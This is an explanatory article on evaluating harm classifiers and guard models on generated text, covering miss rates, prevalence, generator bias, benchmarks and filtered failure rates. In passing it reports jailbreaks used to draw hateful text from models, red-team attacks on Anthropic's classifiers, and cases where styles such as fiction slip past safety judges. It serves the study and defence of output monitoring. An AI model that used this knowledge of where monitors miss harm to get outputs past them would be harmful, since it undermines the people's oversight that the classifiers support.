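# Testing harm classifiers on generated text

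## Why the source of the text matters when a harm classifier is tested

A harm classifier is a machine learning model that estimates whether a text is harmful. Developers of chatbots and other products built on language models run these classifiers alongside the language model, as a check separate from any safety training it has had. Some classifiers check what users type. Others check the language model's output, and these are harder to test than they seem because that output comes from a model its developer can retrain, reconfigure or replace at any time.

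The classifier checks the outputs of a language model, called the generator, which takes in a prompt and writes a completion in reply. Companies that sell or release harm classifiers for this purpose call them guard models (Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are examples), while researchers who use a classifier to score outputs in experiments tend to call it a judge. The meaning of "harmful" varies across these systems. Llama Guard 3 covers 14 categories of hazard, and a research filter may cover only one.

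For each prompt and completion, the classifier returns a score, often a number between 0 and 1. The developer picks a threshold, and the classifier rejects every text that scores at or above it. The product may then show the user a refusal, alert a human reviewer, or have the generator write new completions until the classifier accepts one. In the last case, the generator and classifier together are called a filtered generator.

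### Error rates and prevalence

The miss rate, or false negative rate, of a classifier is the share of harmful texts that it accepts. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless texts that it rejects. Moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of a small Polish guard model that differ only in how the developers calibrated the threshold for crime. The newer version's false alarm rate on ordinary user prompts fell from 1.20% to 0.63%, but its miss rate on a benchmark of toxic prompts rose from about 30% to about 44%.

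Precision is the share of rejected texts that really are harmful. Reviewers and users notice it most, since low precision means that most of the alarms they deal with are false. Unlike the miss rate and the false alarm rate, it depends directly on prevalence, the share of harmful texts among all the texts that reach the classifier. With q for prevalence, m for the miss rate and f for the false alarm rate,

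precision = q(1 − m) / [q(1 − m) + (1 − q)f].

Precision is the share of the texts a classifier rejects that are actually harmful. Suppose a classifier that misses 5% of harmful texts and rejects 2% of harmless ones is given 100,000 texts.

| Prevalence | Harmful texts rejected | Harmless texts rejected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,998 | 5% |
| 2.4% | 2,280 | 1,952 | 54% |
| 10% | 9,500 | 1,800 | 84% |
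| 50% | 47,500 | 1,000 | 98% |

With the same classifier, about one alarm in fifty is false at 50% prevalence, and nearly one in two is false at 2.4%. At 0.1%, false alarms outnumber true ones by about twenty to one.

The formula is simple, but people still apply precision figures from one setting to another. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured how large the resulting error can be, using financial data instead of harmful text. Their detector scanned futures prices for the jumps that follow economic announcements, and they checked its detections against official calendars. Precision was 100% in a pool where every candidate date was a real announcement, 91% where 82% of the dates were real, and 18% where about 10% were. Averaging the first two results would have given an estimate of 95.5% for the third pool, while the formula gave 17.7%.

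Guard models show the same pattern, though less clearly. The newer version of Bielik Guard had a precision of 98.5% on a benchmark of 520 toxic prompts, 97% of them about crime. On 3,000 random prompts from real users, Wróbel and colleagues measured a precision of 77.65%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the team scored categories on the benchmark but only a safe-or-unsafe decision on the user prompts. Both tests also used prompts rather than completions. Still, the drop is in the direction the formula predicts. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 had a precision of only 13.62% on the user prompts.

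A test set with almost no harmless text can also mislead because a classifier that flags everything can score well on it. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, calculated that a classifier that labelled every input as crime and did nothing else would score 0.910 on that same Polish benchmark. The measure was micro F1, a common summary score that combines precision with the share of harmful texts caught. They also found that thresholds fitted on the benchmark made their own classifier flag crime on every safe input.

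Most test sets are less lopsided than this, but many are close to half harmful by design. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), for instance, introduces a benchmark for guards on AI agents in which 14,314 of the 29,972 responses count as positive. Balanced sets are useful because a team needs harmful texts to measure the miss rate, and at a prevalence of 2.4% it has to label about 42 texts to find one. A balanced set can give good estimates of the two error rates, but the precision measured on it is an artefact of the balance.

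### The test distribution

A classifier's miss rate can vary between pools of text, as prevalence can. A developer therefore can't simply measure the miss rate and the false alarm rate once, on any convenient set of texts, and then insert the prevalence expected in use. Huang and colleagues argue roughly that these two rates carry over from one pool to the next and precision does not, but their own data support the first claim only loosely. The detector caught 90% of the real events in one pool and about two thirds in the other two, and they inserted each pool's own rate to get their close predictions.

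The rates can move much further with harm classifiers. Wróbel and colleagues report that Llama Guard 3 has a published F1 of 0.939 on English responses. Whatever the precision, that score requires a miss rate of no more than about 11.5%. Yet *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models used as content moderators, found that Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. The tests used different texts and probably defined "harmful" differently. Prevalence cannot explain the gap, because the miss rate is calculated only from harmful texts.

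It helps to write down exactly what a test samples from. Let p(x) be the probability that prompt x turns up, and let π(y|x) be the probability that the generator, given x, writes completion y. The pair then enters the test with probability

p(x)π(y|x),

and this product is the test distribution. Now let c(x, y) be 1 when the completion is harmful and 0 otherwise, and let ĉ(x, y) be 1 when the classifier rejects it and 0 when the classifier accepts it. Summing over all prompts and completions,

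prevalence = Σ p(x)π(y|x)c(x, y),

miss rate = Σ p(x)π(y|x)c(x, y)[1 − ĉ(x, y)] / prevalence.

The false alarm rate has the same form, with harmless texts in place of harmful ones. All of these are weighted averages whose weights come from the prompts and the generator, and only ĉ comes from the classifier.

Suppose that 90% of a generator's harmful completions are blunt and 10% are oblique, and that a classifier misses 1% of the blunt ones and 41% of the oblique ones. Its overall miss rate is 5%, as in the table above. The developer then switches to a more fluent generator, whose harmful completions are half blunt and half oblique. The classifier, its threshold and the 2.4% prevalence stay the same, but the miss rate rises to 21%, so the classifier misses 504 harmful texts in every 100,000 texts instead of 120. Precision falls only from 54% to 49%, so a team that checked only the flagged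 texts could easily overlook the change.

A fixed dataset is a finite sample from one prompt distribution, p(x), and one completion distribution, π(y|x). Its prompts depend on who wrote or collected them, and its completions depend on which generators the builders had at the time and the settings they chose. Developers can compare two classifiers fairly by running them on the same texts, and they pay for the labels only once. But the results apply to a product only to the extent that its prompts and completions still resemble the sample, and both distributions keep changing while the product is in use.

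The distribution of completions, π(y|x), can change with a new generator or with different settings on the same model. One such setting is temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each next word. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that when only the random seed changed, models switched between refusing and complying at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0. Each switch from refusal to compliance gives the classifier a different kind of completion, so a test at one temperature samples from a different distribution than a product that runs at another.

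A guard's verdict can depend on the prompt even when the completion stays the same. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, studied products that look up documents and add them to the user's question before the generator answers. They showed five guards each answer twice, once with the plain question and once with the question plus Wikipedia passages. On average, the guards changed their verdict in 8.4% of cases. The researchers checked 150 of these changes by hand, and 64% of them replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one. They also found that answers from different generators affected the guards differently. To detect both effects, a test needs prompts that include the retrieved passages and answers from more than one generator.

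The last cause is the filter itself. If the classifier rejects nine in ten completions to a prompt, a filtered generator needs about ten draws to get one that passes, so the classifier checks about ten texts for that prompt. For a harmless prompt, it usually checks one. Prompts with high rejection rates therefore account for a larger share of the texts the classifier checks than of the prompts users send.

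### The story filter

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) is the most convenient example for working through these problems. It describes a filtered generator for fiction built at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. The system receives three sentences of a story and adds a fourth, which must not introduce a physical injury. Injury stood in for the kind of catastrophic action that a future AI system must never take. The choice was arbitrary, but it let non-experts recognise failures and small models do the task tolerably well. The models were small even for 2022 and the error rates are now of historical interest, but the study remains useful because it documents the prompts, the generator, the classifier and the labels separately.

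Ziegler and colleagues took their prompts from an archive of about 300 GB of stories from the website fanfiction.net. To make an ordinary test case, they drew four consecutive sentences at random, kept the first three as the prompt, and had a generator write a new fourth sentence. The generator was GPT-Neo-2.7B, an openly available language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which they had trained further on the archive and ran at a temperature of 0.9. They call the prompt and completion together a snippet. Their classifier was a version of DeBERTa, a language model suited to classification, with 304 million parameters, which they trained on snippets that people had labelled.

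The labellers used a written definition which, most naturally read, required the completion to introduce a new injury to a person or animal, or to show that an earlier injury was worse than the prompt suggested. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death counted. More than 100 people labelled snippets, but 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. Most training snippets received a single label. Two people labelled every test snippet, and a third settled the 391 disagreements. Only about 0.4% of the 100,033 test snippets were disputed, but the number of disputes was equal to about 16% of the 2,447 snippets finally labelled injurious.

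The answer options also differed between the training and test sets. Labellers of the training data could answer "Unsure", and the team counted those answers as injurious to make the classifier cautious. A misunderstanding with the labelling company removed that option for the test set, so labellers had to mark borderline cases as either injurious or not. The meaning of "harmful" therefore shifted slightly between training and test.

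Of the 166,210 snippets in the training set, 10% were injurious, compared with 2.4% in the test set. The team raised the share in the training set on purpose because injuries were rare in ordinary samples. They wrote word rules (for example, "sliced" together with a weapon such as a sword, and no food such as bread) and picked story passages whose original fourth sentence matched. The generator then wrote a new fourth sentence as usual, so the selection changed the distribution of prompts, p(x), but not the generator's distribution of completions, π(y|x). The team skipped this selection for the test set. A classifier with a miss rate of 5% and a false alarm rate of 2% would have a precision of 84% at the training set's prevalence and 54% at the test set's.

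The real classifier's rates were very different from those because Ziegler and colleagues set its threshold extremely low. They looked for the lowest threshold at which human raters still liked the filtered completions about as well as unfiltered ones, and settled near 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. At that setting, the baseline classifier missed 2 of the 2,447 injurious test snippets and rejected 25.5% of the harmless ones, which works out to a precision of about 9%. This would be intolerable in a chatbot that answers each rejection with a refusal. In the story filter, a false alarm only means drawing another completion from the generator, so precision mattered much less than the effect on the quality of the stories.

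A filter strongly changes the text that its own classifier receives. The classifiers rejected about 25% of random snippets, but 50–60% of the completions that the generator proposed while the filter was running, because the generator repeatedly retried prompts that led to rejections, up to 100 draws.

This setting gives four test distributions. Raw outputs are single completions from the unfiltered generator on ordinary prompts, as in the 100,033 test snippets. Filtered outputs are the completions the classifier accepts, so any harm in them is harm it has missed. Rollouts are longer texts that the filtered generator builds by adding each accepted sentence to the next prompt. Filan suggested them as a halfway point between ordinary and adversarial inputs in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, a podcast interview with the study's lead author. Texts written to fool the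 classifier come from people or programs that search for harmful text it scores low, and the generator might almost never produce them.

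## Choosing the generator and checking its bias

Every generator produces some subjects, styles and kinds of harm more often than others, and a test built from its outputs inherits this generator bias. The Redwood team introduced such a bias into their story filter project by accident. When they prepared fan fiction to train their generator, they sorted the stories alphabetically and took the first part of the list. Most of it turned out to be about Alex Rider, a teenage spy from a series of novels, with a little *Alice in Wonderland* and *Animorphs* mixed in. Ziegler told Filan that the mistake dated from very early in the project. The team left it alone because all the data collected up to then consisted of this generator's completions, which would have made correcting it awkward.

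Ziegler named two possible consequences. First, the error rates on ordinary samples may hold only for the injuries common in spy fiction, such as gunshot wounds. Filan suggested that a wider sample might have included a character in *Alice in Wonderland* who turns into a mushroom, or an alien genocide in *Animorphs* that a reader without the background might not recognise as violent. Second, the bias may affect how much the filter appears to reduce story quality, because a generator that keeps bringing up Alex Rider probably writes worse than it could have, and a filter does less damage to text that is already poor. Both men's impression was that the published samples looked acceptable. Measuring either effect would have required a second generator, trained on a random sample of the archive, and a new set of labels.

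### Where test texts can come from

Real traffic is the most direct source, because when the deployed model answers real users, both the prompts and the completions come from the distributions the developer cares about. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic used such traffic to test the classifiers that stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team ran the new system in shadow deployment, where it scored live traffic without acting on its verdicts. It flagged 0.05% of exchanges. The earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had refused 0.38%.

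A flag rate is useful even without labels, because it limits how common false alarms can be. If a classifier flags 0.05% of traffic, at most 0.05% of traffic can be false alarms. But the flag rate doesn't measure misses, so a classifier that never flagged anything would look perfect by this measure. To find misses, people would have to read exchanges that the classifier accepted, and they might read a very large number before finding a single request for help with a weapon. Also, before a new model launches, its developer has only the old model's traffic, in which the prompts are roughly right but the completions came from a different model.

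Anthropic used other texts to fill these gaps. It trained the classifiers on synthetic data based on a constitution, a written description of permitted and forbidden content. It set thresholds on WildChat, a public collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT, so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of them. To look for misses, it had people attack the system for more than 1,700 hours. The team therefore measured false alarms and misses on different texts, which is sensible as long as nobody combines the two results to calculate precision.

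A developer can also run the deployed model on prompts written for the test. The text then comes from the right generator, and the prompts can cover subjects that users seldom raise, but their range depends on the people who write them. In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested hate-speech detectors on the answers to six prompt templates, three hostile and three neutral or positive, filled in with the names of 34 identity groups. They sent each prompt to six language models three times unaltered and three times inside each of two jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training). Three of the researchers labelled the 11,016 outputs. After they discarded refusals, 7,838 texts remained, of which 3,641 were hateful. Jailbroken models wrote 3,301 of the hateful texts, and models without a jailbreak wrote 340.

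This way of collecting harmful text works less well as models become safer. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure with nine generators. GPT-4 produced 321 hateful texts in the original study but none in the repeat. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-OSS and GPT-5-nano, also produced none. GPT-3.5's count fell from 1,079 to 455 because only one of the jailbreaks still worked on it. Naming a commercial model is therefore not enough to specify its distribution of completions.

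If a generator produces no hateful texts, a detector's miss rate on it is undefined (zero divided by zero), and a report should list it as unmeasurable rather than as zero. The false alarm rate is still measurable, since the three OpenAI models wrote between 315 and 699 harmless answers each. Becker and colleagues nevertheless conclude that detectors do worse on newer models such as GPT-5 than on GPT-3.5. Missed hate speech from GPT-5-nano can't explain that difference, because their sample contained no hateful texts from that model.

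A team that needs harmful texts can use a model that refuses less. Mistral-Instruct, a small open model, wrote 1,253 hateful texts in response to the same 1,836 requests. An uncensored model, which has no safety training or has had it removed, would probably write more. But its harmful texts may not resemble those of the deployed model. When a well-trained chatbot does produce harmful text, it might surround the harmful part with warnings or stop halfway through the answer, while an uncensored model just answers. The closest substitute is probably a version of the deployed model without the safety training, if the developer has access to one.

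Anthropic used an unguarded model differently, as a baseline for its attack tests. Language models graded each answer against a checklist for the question, and an answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as the answer from a model without safeguards. This definition of harm depends on what that model can do, and a more capable one would raise the threshold.

Texts from weak models are also harder to label. Shen and colleagues measured agreement between their labellers with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.96 for texts from GPT-4 and 0.95 for GPT-3.5, but 0.71 for Dolly2 and 0.61 for OPT, both small open models. If people can't agree on whether rambling texts are hateful, some of a detector's apparent errors on those texts will be errors in the labels.

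### Public benchmarks

Public benchmarks are the cheapest source because someone else has already paid for the labels. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports where the responses came from in several sets that developers commonly use to test guard models.

| Benchmark | Who wrote the responses | Harmful and harmless responses in Liu and colleagues' tests |
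|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Alpaca-7B | 1,106 and 894 |
| SafeRLHF | Alpaca-7B, Alpaca2-7B and Alpaca3-8B | 1,000 and 1,000 |
| HarmBench | Various models | 270 and 326 |
| WildGuardMix | Several language models | 285 and 1,440 |
| Aegis | Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Prompts only |

The responses in BeaverTails come from Alpaca-7B, a small research model from 2023, so a guard's score on BeaverTails measures its errors on text from a model that few products would run today. SafeRLHF shares its prompts with BeaverTails, which adapted many of them from HH-RLHF, an older dataset that Aegis also draws on. Good scores on all three are weaker evidence than they seem, because the tests are not independent.

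Many test sets contain no model responses. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports results for two guard models on two public sets: OpenAI's 2022 moderation set and ToxicChat, which consists of user queries to an open-source chatbot. Both models had an F1 of 82.9% on the moderation set, and they scored 79.3% and 79.9% on ToxicChat. Because these sets contain older texts and user queries, the results are weak evidence of how well the guards classify answers written by a 2025 model. On OpenAI's internal test set, the two guards got every label right for 46.3% and 43.6% of texts, but this measure is much stricter, so the figures are not comparable with the F1 scores.

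Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, merged four public datasets into a benchmark of 79,331 texts and ran 14 guard models on it. They tested only prompts, and they acknowledge that every harmless text came from one source, RealToxicityPrompts. That dataset supplied 85% of the benchmark, and its labels came from Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier. For most of the texts, the benchmark therefore measures how closely a guard agrees with Perspective.

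The averages also hide large differences between the sources. Qwen Guard caught more of the harmful texts overall than any other guard. It missed none of the 103 texts from HarmBench but 45% of the 154 from StrongREJECT. The next four guards in the ranking missed none of the StrongREJECT texts.

### How much the errors depend on the writer

In most comparisons between generators, content and style change together, but in *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) changed only the style. They took 100 model responses that people had labelled, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as bullet points, as a news report and as a story. New human labels agreed with the original ones in at least 99% of cases, so the rewriting had left the harm in place. The researchers then ran four safety judges on all the versions.

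Bullet points made little difference. The story style raised the miss rate of HarmBench's judge from 0.12 to 0.36, or from 6 to 18 of the 50 harmful responses. ShieldGemma's miss rate rose from 0.50 to 0.70 and WildGuard's from 0.02 to 0.12. All three also gave fewer false alarms on stories, so they were more lenient towards stories in general, and a lower threshold might catch some of the missed responses. Llama Guard 3 became slightly stricter, with one fewer miss and three more false alarms.

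The numbers are small (WildGuard's change amounts to five texts), and one rewriting model produced all the stories. But the 12 extra misses by HarmBench's judge are hard to attribute to chance, because the comparison uses the same 50 responses before and after rewriting. A product that writes fiction would need its own test of any of these judges.

HateBench compares whole generators. Shen and colleagues ran eight detectors on texts from six models and on human-written social media posts. The table below shows part of their results, with OpenAI's moderation service listed as Moderation. Scores are F1 averaged over the hateful and harmless classes.

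| Detector | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Vicuna | OPT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.885 | 0.715 | 0.679 |
| Moderation | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.909 | 0.726 | 0.632 |
| TweetHate | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.949 | 0.731 | 0.742 |

The choice of generator changes which detector looks best. Moderation outperforms TweetHate on GPT-3.5 text but does much worse than it on GPT-4 text, so a team that tested only on GPT-3.5 would pick the wrong detector for a product built on GPT-4. All three detectors also score lower on human posts (last column) than on text from most of the models. Results on human posts are therefore a poor guide to results on generated text, even though developers trained many of these detectors on human posts.

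In Shen and colleagues' results, Perspective was slightly better at catching hate speech from GPT-4 than from GPT-3.5, but it wrongly flagged far more of GPT-4's harmless text. This seems to conflict with their conclusion that detectors struggle with hate speech from newer models, at least for Perspective. Its false alarm rate rose from 18.5% for GPT-3.5 to 53.7% for GPT-4. The researchers attribute the rise to swearing, since 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts contained profanity, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. The miss rate, calculated from the false alarm rates, the F1 scores and the number of texts in each class, was about 6% for GPT-3.5 and 2% for GPT-4.

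Prevalence accounts for much of the rest. About 72% of the GPT-3.5 texts were hateful, compared with 31% of the GPT-4 texts. If Perspective had made errors at the same rates as on the GPT-4 texts, but 72% of the texts had been hateful, its F1 would have been about 0.75. So roughly half of the fall from 0.878 to 0.621 comes from the change in error rates and half from the different mix of hateful and harmless texts, which can't be seen from the F1 scores alone.

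Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models built for chatbots on a set of responses to jailbreak attacks from HarmBench. They split the responses by the model that wrote them and ran the guards on ten of the resulting groups. MD-Judge, a guard from academic researchers, had an F1 of 55.6% on responses from Llama 2 and 92.6% on those from Zephyr. WildGuard's range was narrower, from 80.0% to 94.5%.

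They were mainly interested in calibration, that is, whether a guard that reports 90% confidence is right 90% of the time. To measure it, they sorted the verdicts into 15 bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of texts in bin b, N is the total, and the other two terms are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. The original Llama Guard had an error of 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on those from Solar. This matters for anyone who sets a threshold. A score of 0.9 may be strong evidence of harm in one model's text and weak evidence in another's, so a threshold chosen on the old generator may not suit the new one.

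These figures need some caution, partly because each group held only 33 to 69 responses. If 30 of them are harmful and a guard misses 3, its miss rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 27%. Small bins also raise the measured calibration error, even for a perfectly calibrated guard. Eight of the nine guards had their lowest F1 on Llama 2, which may reflect Llama 2's behavior more than the guards' accuracy. If it refused most of the attacks, its group would contain few harmful responses, and a few false alarms would lower the F1 considerably.

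An extra test with commercial models supports this reading. All nine guards had a calibration error of zero on GPT-4's responses, because the attacks failed and GPT-4 gave clear refusals, which are easy to classify. A guard can therefore look perfectly calibrated when the generator produces only easy cases.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the variation comes partly from the guards' training. Llama Guard was trained on responses from internal Llama models, and the Aegis guards on responses from Mistral. WildGuard and HarmBench's two classifiers were trained on responses from a wider mix of models and mostly did better. The idea is plausible, but HarmBench's classifiers had an advantage because their developers had used this same set of responses for validation. WildGuard is better evidence for the idea, but even its calibration error ranged from 9.2% to 37.3%.

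Label errors can also depend on which model generated the text. Becker and colleagues had too many texts (16,524) to label by hand, so they used GPT-5-mini and checked 100 texts per generator by hand. Their labels differed from GPT-5-mini's on 36% of the OPT texts they checked, 22% of the Dolly2 texts and none of the GPT-5-nano or GPT-OSS texts. Most of the disagreements on OPT were over harmless texts that GPT-5-mini had labelled as hate. A detector that correctly classified those texts as harmless would be scored as wrong. Becker and colleagues also suspect that OpenAI's newer moderation model performed best on their data partly because an OpenAI model had supplied the labels.

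### Crossing generators with classifiers

Testing several classifiers on text from several generators, in every combination, can reveal generator bias. Three generators and three classifiers make nine combinations but need only three sets of labels, because all the classifiers can be tested on the same labeled texts. Adding a classifier requires no new labels, so most of the budget should go to generators. A reasonable choice of generators would be the deployed model, its likely successor, a model from another developer, and one that refuses rarely enough to supply harmful texts.

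Every generator should get the same prompts, at the settings the product will use. Refusals should be kept in the test set, because a deployed classifier often receives them and may raise false alarms on them. HateBench dropped them, which suits a study of hate speech. The labellers should not know which model wrote a text. If a language model does the labelling, people should check a sample from each generator separately, since an average agreement of 88%, as in Becker and colleagues' study, can include 64% on one generator and 100% on another.

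The classifier's threshold and instructions have to stay the same across the cells. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) reworded the safety policies given to language-model judges while keeping the meaning the same. The rewording alone reversed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the variation between identical runs. Their texts were records of AI agents at work, but in any crossed test, the effect of rewording the instructions halfway through could easily be mistaken for a difference between generators.

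A team that trains the classifier itself should leave one generator out of the training set, test the classifier on that generator's texts, and compare the result with that of a classifier trained on the same number of texts from all the generators. If the miss rate on a generator is 5% when its texts are in the training set and 12% when they are not, the seven-point gap is a rough forecast of how much the miss rate will rise when the developer replaces the model and keeps the old classifier. Closely related models belong on the same side of the split, because holding out one version of a model while training on its predecessor would make the forecast too optimistic.

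Each cell should show the number of harmful and harmless texts, the miss rate and the false alarm rate. An average over the cells is a poor summary because no product uses an average of generators. The worst cell is often more useful, if it contains enough texts for its error rates to be reliable.

When two cells differ, the cause may be the prompts, the responses or the prevalence. Running two generators on the same prompts shows the effect of the responses, and running one generator on two sets of prompts shows the effect of the prompts, including any change they cause in what the generator writes. Testers can account for prevalence without another experiment by comparing miss rates and false alarm rates separately, then calculating precision or F1 for the product's expected prevalence.

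A blank response is a useful extra control. Liu and colleagues replaced responses with a single space and ran three versions of Llama Guard on them. Llama Guard 3 gave the blank response an average 63% probability of being safe when the prompt was harmless, but only 16% when the prompt was harmful. A guard that relies this heavily on the prompt will do well when the generator complies with harmful requests, but may raise false alarms on refusals.

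Anthropic's comparison of two classifier systems left out the combinations needed to separate the effect of the classifier from that of the model it guarded. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers discovered serious weaknesses about half as often in a new classifier as in the previous system (0.009 versus 0.019 per thousand queries). But the new classifier was guarding Claude Opus 4, and the previous system was guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7. The team argues that this hardly matters because the 2025 work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier, and they may well be right. Testing both systems on one of the two models would have settled the question, but it would have taken many more hours of attacks.

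Some classifiers do not fit easily into such a grid. The 2026 Anthropic system includes linear probes, which use the generator's internal numbers instead of the text. A probe takes the numbers the generator computes as it writes each word or part of a word, multiplies them by learned weights, and turns the sum into a probability of harm. This adds almost no computation, because the generator has to compute those numbers anyway. But the weights fit only one model, so every new generator needs a new probe and a new test. A team can still use harmful texts from elsewhere by feeding them through the guarded model and recording its internal numbers, but these may differ from the numbers the model produces when it writes its own text. Error rates measured on borrowed texts therefore need to be checked against at least some harmful texts that the guarded model wrote itself.

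### Reusing old labels for a new generator

Labels are expensive, and a developer who changes the generator will want to keep the old ones. In principle, this is possible by reweighting. If the prompts stay the same, each old text receives the weight

w(x, y) = π_new(y|x) / π_old(y|x),

so that a text the new generator is twice as likely to write counts double. The new miss rate is then approximately

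Σ w(x, y)c(x, y)[1 − ĉ(x, y)] / Σ w(x, y)c(x, y),

where the sums run over the old labelled texts. No one has to label anything new.

The method requires the developer to calculate how likely each generator is to write a given text at the settings the product uses, but many commercial services do not provide the necessary probabilities. The old generator must also have had some chance of writing everything the new one writes. If the new generator hides harmful advice in verse and the old one never did, the old sample contains no such poems, so reweighting it cannot account for them.

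Even when both requirements are met, long texts can get extreme weights. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The weight is therefore also a product, with one ratio per token. If the new model gives each token 1.05 times the probability the old model did, the weight is 1.05^20, or about 2.7, for 20 tokens (about one sentence) and 1.05^200, or about 17,000, for 200 tokens.

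One such text can dominate a test. The usual measure of this effect is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², the number of equally weighted texts that would be about as informative. If 999 texts have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 17,000, the effective sample size is 1.1. The estimated miss rate then depends almost entirely on whether the classifier caught that one text.

In practice, the ratios vary from token to token and partly cancel out. If their logarithms vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the weights are roughly lognormal, the effective share of the sample is about e^(−0.04T) for texts of T tokens. That is 45% at 20 tokens and 0.03% at 200. A set of 10,000 labelled sentences would have an effective size of about 4,500, but for 10,000 labelled answers of a few paragraphs it would be three or four.

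Ziegler told Filan that the story filter's team reused one labelled set to evaluate four classifiers. They could do this because they changed only the filter and kept the same generator, so their weights did not involve a ratio between two language models.

For longer texts, reweighting by a few broad categories, such as the type of harm, the style or the length, is safer. The team measures the classifier's miss rate in each category on the old texts and estimates how common each category is among the new generator's harmful outputs. In the earlier example of blunt and oblique harm, the developer could predict the higher miss rate from the new generator's share of oblique texts alone.

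This assumes that the new model's oblique texts are exactly as hard for the classifier to detect as the old model's. The HateBench results cast doubt on assumptions of this kind. Labelling a few hundred texts from the new generator, mostly in the categories with the highest miss rates, would show whether this one holds.

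## Measuring how often harm gets through the filter

The filtered failure rate is how often users of a filtered generator see harmful text. It depends on the classifier's miss rate, but also on how often the generator proposes harm and how many completions the system draws before the classifier accepts one. Every extra draw is another chance for the classifier to accept a harmful text by mistake. Ziegler gave Filan the example of a prompt that often leads to injuries. The system may have to draw 20 completions before the classifier accepts one, and if the classifier misses an injury in any of them, the reader sees it.

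For a single prompt, the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that a share h of the generator's completions are harmful, and that the classifier has a miss rate of m and a false alarm rate of f. On any one draw, the classifier accepts a harmful text with probability hm and a harmless text with probability (1 − h)(1 − f). The system keeps drawing until one of these happens, so the probability that its output is harmful is

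hm / [hm + (1 − h)(1 − f)].

With a miss rate of 1% and a false alarm rate of 25%, this gives the following results.

| Harmful share of completions | Average draws per output | Probability of a harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3 | 0.013% |
| 50% | 2.6 | 1.3% |
| 90% | 11.9 | 10.7% |
| 99% | 57.5 | 57% |

The classifier has the same error rates in every row. In the last row, the generator writes harmless text so rarely that the first completion to pass the filter is more likely to be harmful than harmless.

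Equivalently, filtering multiplies the odds of harm by m/(1 − f), which is 1/75 here. False alarms therefore make the system slightly less safe, because they remove harmless texts that would have ended the search. Lowering the threshold helps only if it reduces the miss rate by a larger proportion than it reduces the share of harmless texts that pass. For example, cutting the miss rate from 1% to 0.9% while raising the false alarm rate from 25% to 40% would increase the filtered failure rate.

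### Estimating the rate from unfiltered texts

The most direct way to measure the filtered failure rate is to run the filtered generator on a sample of prompts and have people label its outputs. This works well for one classifier, but Redwood had four, and each would have needed its own labelled set. Ziegler also told Filan that the team had already collected labels for its unfiltered snippets when it realised that the usual calculation did not give the number it wanted. The team developed the estimator partly to fix this problem.

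The usual calculation finds the share of accepted test texts that are harmful. This gives too little weight to prompts whose completions the classifier rejects most often, because the test set contains only one completion per prompt. If the classifier accepts 8% of the completions to some prompt, that prompt has only an 8% chance of appearing among the accepted texts. In use, the system would keep generating completions for that prompt until the classifier accepted one.

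To correct this, let a(x) be the probability that the classifier accepts a completion to prompt x. The filtered generator writes each acceptable completion y with probability π(y|x)/a(x), so

filtered failure rate = Σ p(x)π(y|x)c(x, y)[1 − ĉ(x, y)] / a(x).

Without the division by a(x), this would be the share of raw outputs that are harmful and pass the classifier. The test set is already drawn from p(x)π(y|x), so we only need to weight each accepted text by 1/a(x).

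Ziegler and colleagues estimated a(x) by generating K = 100 fresh completions to the prompt and counting the share that the classifier accepted. If w(x) is 1 divided by that share, the estimated filtered failure rate is

Σ w(x)c(x, y) / Σ w(x),

where both sums run over the accepted test texts only. A prompt appears among the accepted texts with probability a(x) and then counts 1/a(x) times, so on average every prompt counts once. The total weight should therefore be close to the number of prompts in the test, which is a useful check for errors in the code.

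The extra completions don't need labels, since only the classifier has to process them. But the method requires more than 7 million completions for the roughly 73,000 snippets that the baseline classifier accepted. That is manageable for single sentences from a small model, but could take a lot of compute for long answers from a large one.

A team that wants only the filtered failure rate can also leave the rejected texts unlabelled, because neither sum includes them. Lowering the threshold never adds texts to the accepted set, so labels for the texts accepted at the highest threshold the team is considering cover every lower threshold too. The team still needs to label the rejected texts if it also wants the miss rate or the false alarm rate.

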